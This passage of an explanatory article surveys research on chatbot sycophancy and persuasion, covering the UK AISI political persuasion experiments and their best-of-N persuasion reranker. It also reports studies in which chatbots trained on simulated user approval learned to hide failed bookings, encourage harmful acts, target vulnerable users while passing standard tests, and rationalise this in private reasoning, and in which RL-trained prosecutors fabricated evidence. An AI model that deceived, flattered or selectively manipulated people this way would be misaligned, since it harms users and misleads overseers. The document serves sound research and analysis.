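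Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day work week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. They also rated the accurate version less respectful than any of the others. Extra sycophancy did not significantly raise ratings above the default's, perhaps because the default was already very agreeable.

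This experiment doesn't show that users knowingly prefer errors. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on trivia but approval in discussions of opinion, and the instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and its willingness to disagree. Part of the penalty may be for bluntness, which a developer could reduce without giving up accuracy, as with the tactful correction in the bakery example.

### Sycophancy in current models

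The default version in that experiment had no instruction to please anyone, but its answers matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 percent of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would average 50 percent. When users said they really liked an argument, poem or piece of mathematical work, the model's feedback became more positive in 94.7 percent of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 2.2 percent when they said they disliked it.

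Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages designed to get them to endorse a claim that needed correction or qualification. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Memory features that personalize an assistant can therefore add to sycophancy without further training on approval. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

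Lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) showed eight models pairs of conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were more likely to accept a challenge to their own answer when a user raised it in conversation than when they compared the two answers side by side. Casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques, even when the user gave almost no reasons. These models are older, but Naveed and Fain's results suggest the same thing, because all four versions had about the same knowledge but differed in how readily they gave in.

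Besides approval clicks, this behavior could come from the language models that developers increasingly use as judges during training. A judge told to reward empathy or supportiveness may also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasized or played down such values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasized them. The team chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

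### What laboratories now do with user signals

OpenAI kept using user feedback. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. For GPT-5, released later in 2025, OpenAI reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 on its offline test, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

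Meta has become more cautious about training on reactions. In 2025, Han and colleagues put the love score directly into reinforcement learning. A year later, Nie and colleagues used forecasts of users' reactions only to help choose training examples for Meta's AI characters, and they dropped their forecast of hearts. They preferred annotators' choices as the main reward because they could check and filter those choices, which made the signal cleaner, though it still measured engagement.

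Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to endorse a dubious belief or take over a personal decision, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N replies (best-of-N). Raising N did not change the rate of harmful replies much. The reward model had not learned the preference visible in users' raw clicks, but it did not counteract that preference either. The researchers call for reward models that explicitly score whether a reply leaves people better able to judge and act for themselves.

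The longer time horizon OpenAI proposed would help if users eventually discover which answers were wrong. But HH reportedly also did well on daily return visits, and people may keep returning to an assistant that flatters them. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found a similar problem at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In simulated conversations, they chose replies using a weighted mix of 26 predicted user behaviors, including insight, appreciation and return visits. A score that rewarded only the user's agreement with the chatbot produced 95 percent of the mix's gain in predicted retention.

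Scores based on how users responded to the chatbot also led the simulated users to write shorter messages. Signs of distress fell, apparently because users were disclosing less, so a company that tracked only retention and distress would have counted this as a success. Slingshot kept the full mix because it raised appreciation and positive feelings without a significant change in distress. It then trained a model on the choices the mix produced, which increased long-term retention in a live test.

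## The UK political experiments: choosing the reply most likely to change a mind

A company's logs record clicks and return visits, but not changes of opinion. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and colleagues at several universities measured how much chatbots changed people's opinions and checked the chatbots' factual claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models, 707 political issues and 466,769 checked claims.

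The participants were 42,357 adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some joined more than one experiment. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Conversations could run from 2 to 10 turns and lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

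Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading its arguments did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

### How the reranker chose each reply

To build the reranker, the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o. The reward model learned to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At every turn, the system used best-of-N selection to pick the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness, from 12 candidates in the second experiment and 20 in the third. This did not change the persuading model's weights, unlike systems that train the persuader itself by RL. The procedure did not check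 whether the candidates were true.

The reward model had a harder task than Chai's, whose training data had a label for every reply. Participants in the UK experiments gave their opinion only before and after the whole conversation. If someone's opinion moved 12 points over seven turns, the data didn't show which reply had moved it, so the reward model could learn this only from patterns across thousands of conversations.

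### Effects on persuasion

The clearest test used two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The team compared the plain models with three alternatives: adding the reranker, training the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and doing both.

The reranker raised persuasion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Imitation raised it by 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The reranker worked about as well with imitation as without it. For comparison, the team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation adds about 1.6 points.

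The smaller Llama gained enough to match or exceed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues put the change at roughly 6 to 9 points in their preprint. They warn that people with few resources could use this method to turn a small model into a strong persuader, without the safeguards of a commercial service. In this experiment, though, the small model still depended on a large one, because a version of GPT-4o scored all its candidate replies.

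Commercial models gained much less. In the second experiment, the reranker changed the persuasiveness of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by −0.08 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the third, it added 0.80 points across GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o. The weighted average of the two results is 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8.

The team suggests that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reranker less to choose from. This fits the earlier formula for best-of-N, in which the gain is proportional to the spread among the candidates. A mismatch between the reward model and the replies is a less likely explanation, at least for GPT-4o, because the reward model had learned from GPT-4o's own conversations. The number of candidates also cannot explain why a gain appeared only in the third experiment, because going from 12 candidates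 to 20 raises the expected maximum by only 15 percent.

All the candidates at a given turn also followed the same instructions. The team had randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to provide facts and evidence. The reranker could therefore choose among 12 stories, but not between a story and a set of statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reranker with that wider choice would persuade better, so their result is probably nearer the low end of what reranking can achieve.

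Information about the listener helped little. In some conversations, the reward model received the participant's age, politics, initial opinion and reasons for it. This and two other methods of personalization added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point.

### Effects on accuracy

To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-4o extract every checkable claim from the chatbots' messages. A version of the same model with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the team counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By this standard, 81 percent of the claims were accurate.

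To test the method, two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages. Their average accuracy ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84, and their claim counts at 0.87. These results support comparisons between conditions more than they support the exact percentages, because a model that rated accuracy consistently too low or too high could produce the same correlations. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was not among the least accurate models.

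The reranker lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.22 percentage points. Other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Adding the reranker to Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
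| Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | +2.29 (average for all models) | −16 |

In the last row, the persuasion figure compares the information prompt with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while the accuracy figure compares it with the other seven prompts combined. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with the others. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 percent in the second experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in the third.

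Llama's accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each point of persuasion gained with the reranker. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for each point gained between the two versions of GPT-4o. Most of the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that the study is known for therefore came from a one-paragraph instruction and from OpenAI's training, and little came from choosing replies by predicted belief change.

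A small loss of accuracy is about what one would expect if persuasiveness and accuracy are only weakly negatively correlated. If accuracy varies among the candidates with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented example earlier, a correlation of −0.14 between predicted persuasion and accuracy would be enough to produce a 2.2-point drop with 12 candidates.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which part of the newer GPT-4o's training made it more persuasive and less accurate. OpenAI released this version about a month before the sycophantic update it later withdrew, and says it introduced the new thumbs-up signal in that update. More advanced models weren't reliably more accurate. In the second experiment, over 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

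Imitation and reranking had opposite effects on accuracy, even though both drew on successful conversations. This may be because imitation copies everything in those conversations, including features that didn't contribute to their success. Many of them came from GPT-4o, so Llama may have picked up GPT-4o's more careful handling of facts along with its arguments. The reward model used for reranking learns only what separates more persuasive conversations from less persuasive ones. If accuracy doesn't help predict persuasion, training won't teach the reward model to favor it.

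### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these results to information density, their term for the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Of the eight prompts, the one that asked for facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two prompts based on well-known theories of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties the case to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

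Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few prompts (95 percent interval: 0.09 to 0.99). In a broader analysis of every combination of model, prompt and training, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

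Other experiments also found that chatbots persuade less when they can't use facts. PsyPost describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which conversations of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. When the chatbots could not use facts and evidence, they lost more than half of their effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, forbidding facts and rational argument also made the chatbot much less persuasive.

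Density could cause the trade-off with accuracy if, as AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests, models eventually run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows eight well-supported facts in favor of a policy, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and that anything it adds beyond those has a 60 percent chance. On average, 88 percent of its claims will be right if it makes 10, but only 71 percent if it makes 25, even though nobody has selected for falsehood.

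The March 2025 GPT-4o followed the same pattern. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If the accuracy rates are right, the information prompt gave a participant about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 and 2 with the other prompts. Whether this leaves people better informed depends on how well they can tell which claims are accurate.

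Density explains the reranker's loss of accuracy better than its gain in persuasion. The Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation with the reranker. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15 percent of the actual gain of 2.32. The rest must have come from something else, such as better arguments or a better choice of facts, unless each claim adds far more persuasion in a Llama conversation than elsewhere.

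But the extra claims could easily account for the whole loss of accuracy. If Llama's conversations resembled the study's average, with 5.6 claims of which 84 percent were accurate, adding claims that were accurate about 71 percent of the time would lower the overall share by 2.2 points.

### Whether false claims persuade better

A reranker might also select false claims because they persuade people. An invented statistic can be more dramatic than any real one, and the speaker can fit it to the argument. If this were the main reason for the lower accuracy, removing false claims would make the replies much less persuasive.

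The team tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and lowered persuasion by 0.7 points, though the drop in persuasion could be due to chance. The reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval of about −1.7 to +0.3 points for the change in persuasion, so the instruction probably didn't make the model meaningfully more persuasive.

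This was a mild test, however, because Llama's claims became only slightly less accurate. The model may have mostly ignored the instruction, or its inventions may have happened to be plausible. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot that fabricated most of its evidence would be more or less persuasive. Still, the broader data are consistent with the test's result. After the team accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

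False claims therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, not the source of the persuasion. This should make it easier for a developer to remove them without making the replies less persuasive, but someone who optimizes only for persuasion has no incentive to do so.

### Combining the most persuasive settings

The team also estimated the effect of using every available method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict opinion change from the choice of language model, prompt, training and personalization, and used it to pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive. To avoid inflating the result, they made the prediction for each conversation without using data from that conversation. They then looked at how much the participants in those 500 conversations had actually changed their opinions.

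| | Average conversation | Maximum persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Change in opinion, initial opponents | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.8 in a maximally persuasive one. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation rises more than sevenfold, while their share of all claims nearly doubles.

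The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much less persuasive a system would be without its inaccurate claims. If each claim is worth 0.30 points, a filter that deleted the 6.8 inaccurate claims would reduce the effect by about 2 points, from 15.9 to 13.9. Replacing them with accurate claims might not reduce it at all. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such a filter, and the value per claim comes from a correlation, but the estimate suggests that a truthful system could keep most of its persuasive power. Researchers have tried a simpler remedy, an instruction to be accurate, in experiments on conspiracy beliefs.

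### AI against expert persuaders

A change of 10 or 15 points is hard to judge without a human persuader for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in the UK. The models used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier study, without a persuasion reranker.

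| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them a tool that let them practice against the AI, see which of their conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written in their place. With this coaching, they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

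The AI tied with the coached debaters only when the team held it to message lengths and speeds similar to theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits reduced the AI's claims from 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion.

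This supports the density explanation, but shorter and slower messages differ from the originals in more than the number of claims. People also enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood, although the largest drops were in how strong they found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned. The data also don't show why claims help. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

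The result also suggests diminishing returns. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the value found in the *Science* experiments. This may explain why, in *Just the Facts*, shorter replies with about a third fewer claims were not detectably less persuasive than the originals. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, cutting a third of them would reduce it only about a third as much as cutting from 37 to 12. And if AISI is right that a model uses its best facts first, the last claims in a long list add the least persuasion and are the most likely to be false.

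Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were equally associated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. A developer who scored a chatbot by opinion change or perceived learning would therefore have almost no warning that it had started to misinform people.

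Replies that make many claims can still be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, although all the models had the same instructions to supply information. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the developers' choices.

### From opinions to actions

People can move a slider on a survey without giving anything up, so the same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later,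 the team gave the participants a new £1 bonus, and neither group's donations differed detectably from the control group's.

The changes in opinion also faded. When 2,782 participants answered the policy questions again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining AI effect was statistically significant, and it is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers, since participants would have had to remember for months which answer the researchers wanted.

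A system that selects the replies best at changing opinions may not be the best one for changing behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found sizable effects on political behavior, such as signing petitions, but these were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes. Conversations full of information changed opinions the most but were less effective at producing action. A reranker trained on petition signatures might therefore choose quite different replies from the one in the *Science* study, and it is an open question whether those replies would be more or less accurate.

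### Outside a paid survey

Chatbots have done better against campaign advertisements as models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues. It had 5,267 participants and found no sign that the chatbot was more persuasive than the videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models with 19,145 participants and found that seven chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

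*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, gives less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of advertising's effect on vote choice in real campaigns. The chatbots' effects look much larger, but the experiments measured them under favorable conditions. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid, and in the benchmarking study they could not leave the page for the first 30 seconds.

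A campaign can't count on that much attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* points out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it, and few may volunteer for a long, fact-filled argument about tax policy with a machine. If one voter in twenty agreed to such a conversation and moved 10 points, the average change among everyone approached would be half a point. A 30-second video that moved its viewers by one point would do better if most of those voters watched it.

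Choosing replies by predicted persuasion doesn't solve this problem, because the reranker in the *Science* study scored replies only for people who were already talking to it. Unlike a campaign, a company with a popular chatbot has users who start conversations themselves and come back. The months-long decay in the expert comparison matters less if someone hears the same arguments every week, but the team did not test repeated conversations on one issue, so we don't know whether the effects would add up or level off.

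## Training on simulated listeners: clients, customers, voters and jurors

The UK reranker chose among candidate replies but left the persuading model unchanged. Training the model itself on listeners' reactions takes thousands of conversations, and some of these experiments would be unethical to run on real people because the replies might encourage them to gamble or steal. Researchers therefore use simulated listeners, which are language models told to play a client, a shopper or a juror and react to what they read. The researchers also know the facts of each scenario, so they can count how often the trained model departs from them.

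### Thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model to win the approval of simulated users. The models they used are far weaker than current ones. A second language model read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the top group and less likely to give replies like those in the bottom group. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

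| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes an urge to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error | To hide the error |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

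The original model had safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked about taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and said it was not stealing.

The booking setting shows most clearly how training on user approval can reward lying. Users cannot see the tool's error message, so they know only what the chatbot tells them about the booking. The simulated user tended to give a low rating when the chatbot admitted the error and a high one when it confirmed the booking. A real customer would discover the lie on arriving at the theater, long after rating the conversation. The chatbot also learned to question whether the user should book at all, and to ask for more details as if it hadn't yet tried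 to book.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their experiment are unrealistic. Their booking tool always failed, so the chatbot could never earn a high rating by truthfully confirming a booking. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated later replies more highly. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can learn from such ratings, but not how often a chatbot in a real product would learn it.

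### Targeting vulnerable users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is implausible for therapy conversations, because many people who seek help with an addiction want honest advice, so the team mixed two kinds of users. "Gameable" users, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behavior. The rest, whose profiles suggested independence, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and give everyone else appropriate advice.

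Such a small group can have this effect because the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Average approval is the sum of each group's approval weighted by the group's size, so the chatbot can raise each part separately. The size of the gameable group affects how quickly the chatbot learns, but not which behavior gets the most approval. If the chatbot could not tell the groups apart, harmful replies would increase average approval only if they raised each gameable user's approval by more than 49 times as much as they lowered each other user's.

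The clue to which users will reward harmful replies doesn't have to concern vulnerability. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of users, the profiles differed only in favorite color: users who liked red rewarded harmful replies, and users who liked blue did not. The chatbot learned this pattern faster than it had learned from profiles that mentioned gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible. In another variant, both kinds of users started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot had to infer which kind it was talking to. It became harmful in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

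Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. On two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. For the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users, there was no difference. The test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful replies. A developer looking at average behavior in a live product could also miss the problem, because 98 percent of users would get good advice.

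### Why safety data and filters backfired

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. In therapy conversations, this reduced harmful behavior only a little, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. The team tried four versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

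In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But admitting the error still brought a low rating, so the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, although its instructions explained that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

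In therapy talk and political questions, by contrast, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder. The chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. Removing the worst examples did not change which of the remaining ones users rated highest, so each round of training still favored borderline replies that leaned toward encouragement.

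The team also asked the therapy chatbot to reason in private before answering. This almost never stopped it from giving a harmful reply. It usually reasoned that encouraging the user was for the user's own good, even though its training had not included such reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It makes the private reasoning less useful for spotting harmful replies, because the chatbot can describe a harmful plan as helping the user.

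### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In Williams and colleagues' study, the chatbot's replies competed for a user's approval only with its own earlier replies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated markets in which an audience compares two messages and picks one. The models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

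For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred, in effect the winner of a best-of-2 selection. A second method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the audience's comments.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. But the gains and harms are in different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 7.5 percent gain in engagement means that the trained model's posts won 57.5 percent of the contests against the original model's. The harms are relative increases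 from low starting rates. In the engagement test, disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. Engagement therefore rose by 7.5 percentage points and disinformation by 3.1, which are relative increases of 15 and 189 percent.

Only the two social media figures come from a single trained model. Both sales figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. In the next table, both figures in each row come from the same model, trained with text feedback.

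| Task and model | Wins against the original model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

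The flags mark misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks. With 1,024 test items per task, Qwen's flagged social media posts rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's flagged sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, but this increase is doubtful because El and Zou ran the check three times and two of the runs gave 2.54 percent both before and after training. On social media, Llama won more contests while its disinformation fell by 29 percent, so winning an audience did not always require more false claims.

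El and Zou also use "disinformation" in a narrow sense. Their automated check looked for numbers in a message that were not in the source. It flagged a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from elsewhere, but would miss an invented quotation.

The harms also depended on the audience. The first audience consisted of short biographies, including those of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more contests, on average by at least as much as before. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18 percent on average, and populist language in campaign statements by 19 percent. But average disinformation in elections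 did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell by 6 percent. With the first audience, these two harms had risen by 25 and 22 percent, respectively.

### Prosecutors and a simulated juror

A fixed list of evidence makes false claims much easier to identify. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had already divided the records into separate pieces of evidence. In each game, a model acting as prosecutor received the list of evidence for one case and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. The juror saw the charge and the prosecutor's arguments, but not the list.

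The main prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. After every turn, the juror gave its probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. RL then trained the prosecutor with this reward:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt, μ₃ is the probability after the third turn, and *r_f* is a small bonus for using the required format. The reward doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty or whether the evidence exists.

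Training made both models much more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror's belief in guilt started at 0.1, so the trained prosecutors left the juror about 96 percent sure of guilt on average, and the largest possible shift was 0.9.

Fabrications also rose, from about one per game to more than six. A claim counted as a fabrication if it introduced a specific fact, such as a named witness, document, date or number, that was not on the list. Faulty conclusions from real evidence did not count. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor invented a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, although the latest trials in the collection took place in 1913. The prosecutor had been instructed to be honest about what it presented.

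After 100 training steps, prosecutors trained on the neutral juror fabricated evidence in 73 percent of games, and those trained on the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. Prosecutors had more to gain with the stubborn juror, whose belief could rise by 0.9 from its starting point, compared with 0.5 for the neutral juror. The habit also carried over to roles the 8B model had not been trained for, and its fabrications more than doubled when it acted as a house seller or a nutritionist.

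To count these behaviors at scale, Wei and colleagues used the same model that played the juror, but gave it the evidence list. Computer science PhD students checked its judgments on 30 games and agreed with 95 percent of them. The model could therefore identify fabrications reliably when it had the list. As a juror, it had no list and was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, so an invented note could count for as much as a real one.

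This may explain why the result differs from the UK political experiments, where telling a model to fabricate information did not detectably make it more persuasive. The juror's trust is artificial, but many people also cannot check what a chatbot tells them.

### Honest and dishonest ways to persuade the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Some distort facts, for example by inventing evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what to believe, impersonating an authority or misstating the burden of proof. After training, the number of different misaligned strategies that prosecutors used per game rose by more than 25 percent.

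The team analyzed 8,800 games between untrained prosecutors and the stubborn juror to see which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief. They first removed the average effects of the case and the instructions, because some cases have stronger evidence and some instructions produce better arguments. Misrepresentation, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence had some of the strongest associations with belief change, and they also increased most during training. But logical argument and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point) were also associated with larger changes.

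An honest prosecutor could therefore also earn a high reward. But the reward didn't favor honest strategies over dishonest ones, so training could amplify whichever effective strategies the model found first. These are correlations, however, and a prosecutor may combine several strategies in one argument. The classification is also lenient, since it counts time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable and has no category for leaving out evidence that favors the defendant.

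### Losing the ability to recognize fabrications

A prosecutor that invents a witness may be lying, or it may have lost track of what evidence is on the list. To tell these apart, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training. They showed these claims, along with the real evidence, to the models from each stage and asked whether each claim was true of the case.

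Fabrications from late in training were more obvious and easier for the models to spot. But when shown the same fabricated claim, models with more training accepted it as true more often than models with less. They also made more mistakes when asked about a claim in the middle of the trial, while still acting as prosecutor, than when asked separately.

Wei and colleagues conclude that at least some fabrications are not deliberate lies, because the model fails to recognize them even outside the trial. Asking such a model to check its own claims is therefore a weak safeguard, and it gets weaker as training continues. The errors don't prove that the model has lost the ability to recognize fabrications, because training that rewards arguing for guilt may also make it more inclined to endorse any statement that helps the prosecution.

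### Remedies for the prosecutor

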